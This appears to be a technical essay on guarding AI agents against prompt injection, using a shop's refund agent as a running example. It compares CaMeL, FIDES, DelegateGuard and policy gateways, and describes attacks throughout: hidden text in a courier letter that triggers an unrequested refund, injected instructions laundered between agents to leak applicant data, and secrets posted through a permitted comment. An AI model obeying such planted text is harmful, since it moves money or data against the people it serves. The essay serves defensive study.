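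The shop can now guarantee that, for any message and any model that reads it, a refund runs only if the customer in the token owns the order and the amount is no more than they paid minus earlier refunds.

Every refund must pass both comparisons, because only one line of the program pays money and the program reaches that line only after both have succeeded. The comparisons use the token, the shop's records, and the order number and amount that the model put in the request. It doesn't matter how the model chose that order number and amount, even if it is old, makes mistakes or is entirely under an attacker's control. This argument covers all messages, whereas the developers in the previous section could only estimate a failure rate from 3,000 clean tests.

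The limit also holds over repeated requests, so making many requests can't extract more from an order than making one. Let P be what the customer paid for the order and R the total refunded so far. R starts at 0, which is no more than P. Each new refund a must satisfy a ≤ P − R, so the new total, R + a, is still at most P.

### Four requests at the same check

Customer 12 has paid $60 for order 7604, and customer 58 has paid $480 for order 7731.

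| What happened | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 12 says a supervisor approved a refund on order 7731. | customer 12, order 7731, $480 | refused |
| Customer 12 received order 7604 but says it never came. | customer 12, order 7604, $60 | paid |
| Customer 12 makes the same claim again. | customer 12, order 7604, $60 | refused |
| Customer 58 uploads a courier's letter with hidden text, and the agents order a refund that customer 58 never requested. | customer 58, order 7731, $480 | paid |

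Customer 12 can't get the $480 with any wording, in any language or code, because the function doesn't read the text. This also solves the problem of the one-line request that looked the same whether or not the refund was due.

The $60 claim passes because the rule, like the permission checks described earlier, tests whether an action is authorized, not whether the claim is honest. The shop has at least limited the loss to $60.

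The shop could also require that the courier has no record of delivery, but customer 12 could still lie whenever a driver forgot to scan a parcel, and an honest customer whose parcel went to the wrong door would get nothing. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to factory maintenance by comparing the values in an agent's request with a calibrated physical model of the machine. In both settings, the code can check a claim only as far as the independent evidence about it allows.

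Customer 58's case is a different kind of failure because the customer is honest, the order is theirs and the amount is right, but the instruction came from somebody else's text. If refunds go back to the card used for the purchase, the attacker gains nothing, but the shop still loses $480. The shop could ask customers to confirm each refund on an ordinary web page that the agents don't control. Otherwise, its software has to track which text led to which action.

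### What the proof takes for granted

The argument needs no assumption about the model, but it does need several about the rest of the shop:

- **Every route to the payment service passes the check.** An overnight program that pays refunds from the notes on an order would get round it, as would a second tool with its own payment key.
- **The customer's identity is correct.** A thief with customer 58's login passes as customer 58. An attacker who has taken over the service agent's software may be able to use the tokens of everyone then chatting with it.
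- **The records are current.** If staff refunded an order by phone this morning and the database gets the news tonight, the shop can pay twice.
- **The rule is the right one.** If the developers forget to subtract earlier refunds, the code will enforce the wrong limit every time.

The checking code must also do what its developers intended. For policies longer than this one, *Tether* (2026) writes the policy engine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program, and runs that same verified engine as the monitor.

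Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewing agent in the chain with a routine that forged approvals, and placed two checks in front of the agent that carried out actions. One checked whether the approval had a valid signature, and the other checked whether a fixed policy permitted the action. With both in place, no unsafe action ran, although every review was forged. When they tested each check alone against an attacker who held the signing key, the policy check still blocked every unsafe action, while the signature check blocked none.

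The shop's rule would do worse against that attacker, because it takes the customer's identity from a signed token. Anyone able to sign tokens could pose as customer 58 and get a refund on order 7731, though never more than $480. Safin and colleagues' policy depended only on the action and the data it touched, so a stolen key didn't affect it.

The comparison of the two checks used a single run of 60 tasks. The main policy copied the labels used for scoring, so it could hardly fail. When the attacks were repeated with a separately written policy that had no access to those labels, no unsafe action ran that time either.

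### Do such checks get in the way?

A check at the point of action can help an agent complete more tasks correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a simulated airline help desk whose tools accept any well-formed request. The airline's rules were in a document that the model was supposed to follow. In 78% of the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, it left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

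Four short checks each compare a proposed change with the airline's database before the change is made. One blocks the cancellation of a booking that isn't eligible for it. The agent gets a reason for each blocked change and can try something else. With the checks added, correct outcomes rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was smaller and wasn't repeated.

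The cancellation check produced nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o mini, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. Another of the four checks was right in only 5% of its refusals. Developers therefore have to test each rule on legitimate work, even if the code runs exactly as written. The checks added little in a retail simulation whose tools already enforced the shop's rules.

Reddy and colleagues' software lets an action go ahead if the check on it crashes, so that a bug doesn't block good requests. A payment system shouldn't do this. In the shop, an attacker who found an order number that crashed the check would get an unchecked refund.

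### Keeping hidden text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses cases like customer 58's letter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program with the steps to take. It never reads documents or tool results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
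3. When a step requires understanding a document, the interpreter gives it to another model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and checks it against fixed policies before each tool call.

If customer 58 asks when the parcel will arrive, the plan is to read the courier's letter, extract a date and reply. Hidden text in the letter could make the date wrong, but it couldn't add a refund, because the plan has no refund step.

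*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity to mean that untrusted data can determine which of the planned branches a program takes but cannot create a new one. If the plan was "pay the refund if the letter confirms the loss", a forged letter could still trigger the payment.

AgentDojo is a common benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack software, where testers plant hostile instructions in the data. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence. No attacks succeeded against *CapLite*'s own design, in which no model writes the plan or the policies, and it used 17,100 tokens per task.

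CaMeL's policies matter as much as its separation of models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on newer models with the policies off, and in one group of tests 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In one case the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a loop to carry out whatever the file requested, so the file's author in effect controlled the plan.

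### Labels on everything the agent reads

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets one model plan as it goes and uses labels to limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text. Each piece of data has two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces inherits the restrictions on all of them. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cy may read one file, and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.

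Ordinary code then applies two rules before a tool call:

- an action with consequences may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it;
- data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under these rules alone, an agent that had read one email from outside could do little else. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, and the planning model refers to it by name without reading it. If the plan depends on the text, another model can answer a question about it in a fixed form such as yes or no. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The shop's policy could let such an answer influence a refund even if it didn't let the whole letter do so.

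With the checks on in FIDES, a Microsoft team's system, none of the benchmark's injections caused a real policy breach, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. With the checks off, 21 did, so hiding the text wasn't enough alone. The guarantee covers only the direct flow of secret data into an action, so an observer might still infer something from which tools the agent calls, or when.

The cost in completed tasks was high. These figures are for GPT-4o with no attack under way:

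| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, and more of it with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. Some of the remaining failures were deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

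### When the "user" is another agent

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user is trustworthy. Costa and colleagues say so in FIDES's threat model, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists a trusted request among CaMeL's assumptions. The assumption is still common in new work, such as *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), in which Gao, Zhang and colleagues trace a tool call back to the text that prompted it and treat the user's text as safe. Trusting the user is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose owner has no motive to attack their own mailbox. In the shop, though, the service agent's user is customer 12, who may be malicious, and the refund agent's user is the service agent acting for that customer.

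Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of agents can leak data even when its user is honest. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The applicants' database contained a hostile instruction. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge then put the summary, including the hostile text, into its message to a third agent, which handled email and chat. The third agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planning model read the hostile text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

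They call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is possible in almost any hierarchy of agents where some tool returns untrusted data, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another. The proof shows that some request would expose the weakness, but it doesn't show that such requests are common. In their tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL. All the remaining successes happened at the boundary between agents.

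Their solution splits each message between agents in two. In the shop it would look like this:

```python
# One channel: the letter becomes part of the instruction
refund_agent(f"Handle this claim: {letter}")

# Two channels: the letter stays data
refund_agent("Handle the claim in 'letter'.",
             variables={"letter": letter})
```

The interpreter enforces the split by refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output and by keeping each value's record of origin as it moves between agents. No attack in the tests succeeded against this version, called multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL had lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The drop was smaller for the two strongest models. The interpreter that multi-CaMeL inherits can miss some indirect dependencies,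 so the proof applies less exactly to the program than to the design.

Multi-CaMeL would protect customer 58 from the courier's letter, but it wouldn't stop customer 12, who typed the false approval into the chat, because it still treats the person at the top of the chain as trusted. The service agent would pass the approval on as part of a trusted instruction, and the refund agent would plan to pay $480. To stop that payment, the shop would still need the ten lines of code it began with, a policy on the refund tool that uses the customer's identity and the order's owner.

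Under FIDES, the refund agent's developers must label the service agent's messages either trusted, which makes customer 12's claim trusted too, or untrusted, in which case the rule on consequential actions blocks every refund. Costa and colleagues also allow a finer label that lists everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data. The shop could then permit a refund only if no one but the order's owner had influenced the request. This rule would refuse customer 12's request on order 7731 and the request caused by the courier's letter. It would still allow the false $60 claim, and it would refuse an honest customer whose claim relied on a genuine letter.

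### Limiting what a called agent may do

Other designs are built on the assumption that an agent somewhere in the chain will follow hostile instructions. They limit what that agent can then do, rather than trying to separate good text from bad.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a grant that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more times the agent may delegate. Code outside the model allows an action only if it fits every part of the grant. Grants follow the attenuation rule, and cancelling one also cancels every grant made from it. As with the refund limit, the guarantee is built up step by step. Every action that moves data traces back to a live grant from a user because trusted software creates the original grant, each later grant passed the narrowing check, and each action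 passed the check on its own grant.

In 45 simulated attacks, one small open model proposed what the attacker wanted 42 times and another did so 44 times. DelegateGuard blocked every proposal, as it was certain to do because each attack requested something outside the grant. In a harder set of 26 attacks, most stayed within the granted permissions, and three of the 26 leaked data. In all three, the attacker had a code-review agent post the secret on a public page where it was allowed to comment.

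Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can prevent that, because a rule that ignores a comment's content gives the same result whether the comment is harmless or secret. The same reasoning applies to customer 12's false claim about the $60 parcel. A monitor that read the content stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

An overly broad grant does more damage than a clever attack. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the original grants, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the checking code was unchanged. Each check took one or two microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave out the checking layer.

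In DelegateGuard, the user authorises the task and isn't the attacker. Much of the protection would still hold for customer 12 if the shop wrote the original grant from its own records and included order 7604 but not order 7731. The protection would fail if the software derived the grant from the customer's request.

Muruaga's design counts a malicious user with few privileges among the attackers. Its checks cover the agent's identity, its permitted actions and resources, the current task, approval for high-impact actions, a working audit log and the declared purpose. A supervisor's approval applies to one action with its exact values, so an agent couldn't reuse an approval for $60 on order 7604 to pay $480 on order 7731.

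The design also forbids certain pairs of actions. Reading a confidential file and sending an external email may each be fine, but doing both in one session could leak the file. The software refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a harmful outcome if the list of forbidden pairs covers every such outcome and the software handles requests one at a time.

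The full list blocked all of the attacks in a set of 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was removed from the list. An attacker can also get around the list by reading a file in one session and sending an email in another, because the software keeps no history between sessions.

Muruaga tested the checks by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker had already manipulated the model. This tests the checking code regardless of how easily a particular model can be manipulated. Attempts to send data out failed in all four AgentDojo settings, and 18 of 609 attacks of all kinds succeeded. But on another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action got through, because the type of action was permitted and the harm was in its details. The design does not cover amounts and other values, so the shop would still need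 its own limit on refunds. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the checks lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could.

The customer's position differs from one design to the next:

| Design | Assumption about the user | What still protects the shop from customer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | trusted | policies on the refund tool, if the shop writes them |
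| FIDES | trusted by default | labels that name the customer, plus a rule that uses them |
| DelegateGuard | authorises the task | the original grant, if it comes from the shop's records |
| Muruaga's design | may be malicious | limits on resources, but not the purpose that the user declares |

### Useful work that the rules refuse

Designs that plan first have trouble when the right steps depend on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that these designs offer no solution for tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data, such as following the instructions on a web page. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks that depend on context the agent gathers as it works.

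For a general assistant, this is a serious loss. A user who says "deal with the requests in my inbox" wants the emails to determine what happens next. A refund agent loses much less, because its final step is always the same and the shop knows in advance when that step is allowed. The agent can still read widely and decide flexibly before then. This is probably the strongest practical argument for putting the check at the payment rather than around the whole conversation.

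### Rules that nobody can write in advance

*Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor often can't establish where an instruction came from, and that nobody can fully specify in advance what the user will want. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must therefore sometimes block good work or let an attack through. The paper proposes a third option, holding an action until more is known. In the shop, that could mean holding customer 12's $60 for three days while the courier looks for the parcel. The delay inconveniences honest customers, but a payment is hard to reverse.

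A model can also write the rules. In *Trident* (2026), a model that never reads untrusted data writes a policy for each task from the user's request, the operator's basic policy and the list of tools. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. If a legitimate step falls outside it, the user may have to review that step. That works when the user is the person at risk, but here it would let customer 12 approve their own exception. A shop using this design would have to put the ownership rule in the basic policy, where no request can change it.

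A rule can also be precise and still check the wrong thing, as with the adk-python filter that screened the text of commands rather than their effects. *Tether* points out that earlier monitors assume structured requests with a known meaning, whereas the effect of a command an agent types may be hard to tell from its text. It uses a separate component to infer the effect and then applies its proved policy to that inference, so the proof doesn't cover errors in the inference.

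A check on the payment also doesn't protect against instructions hidden in a notes field. The payment code can ignore that field, but the shop has to treat it as untrusted everywhere else.

### Rules in commercial use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checking layer of this kind. It opened the service to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between agents and their tools checks each call against the customer's rules before letting it through. The rules are outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent.

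Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or in plain English that the service translates into Cedar. According to AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then checks for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. These checks help developers write rules, but they can't show whether a consistent rule is the one the shop meant.

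The rules can refer to the user's identity, the values in a call, and earlier events in the session. For example, they can use those events to require an approval before a transfer or to keep a running total under a budget. So the product can enforce conditions on amounts, which Muruaga leaves to other software.

An example rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, a post on a software company's blog, lets users with the role "refund-agent" issue refunds below 200. That rule would stop customer 12's $480 request only because of its size. It would allow a $150 request on order 7731, because it checks the user's role and the amount but not who placed the order. The shop would need to add a check that the customer requesting the refund placed the order. The simplest place for it is the refund service, which can read the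 order records when it pays.

The gateway only checks traffic that passes through it, so the guarantee doesn't cover tools that an agent can reach directly. AWS also lets rules use a score from its guardrails, such as an estimate of whether a prompt is an attack. A rule that refuses any call above a set score applies the threshold exactly, but an attacker who can lower the score can get past it. The shop could use such a score to refuse some requests that the ownership rule allows, but it would lose the guarantee if it skipped the ownership rule whenever the score was low.
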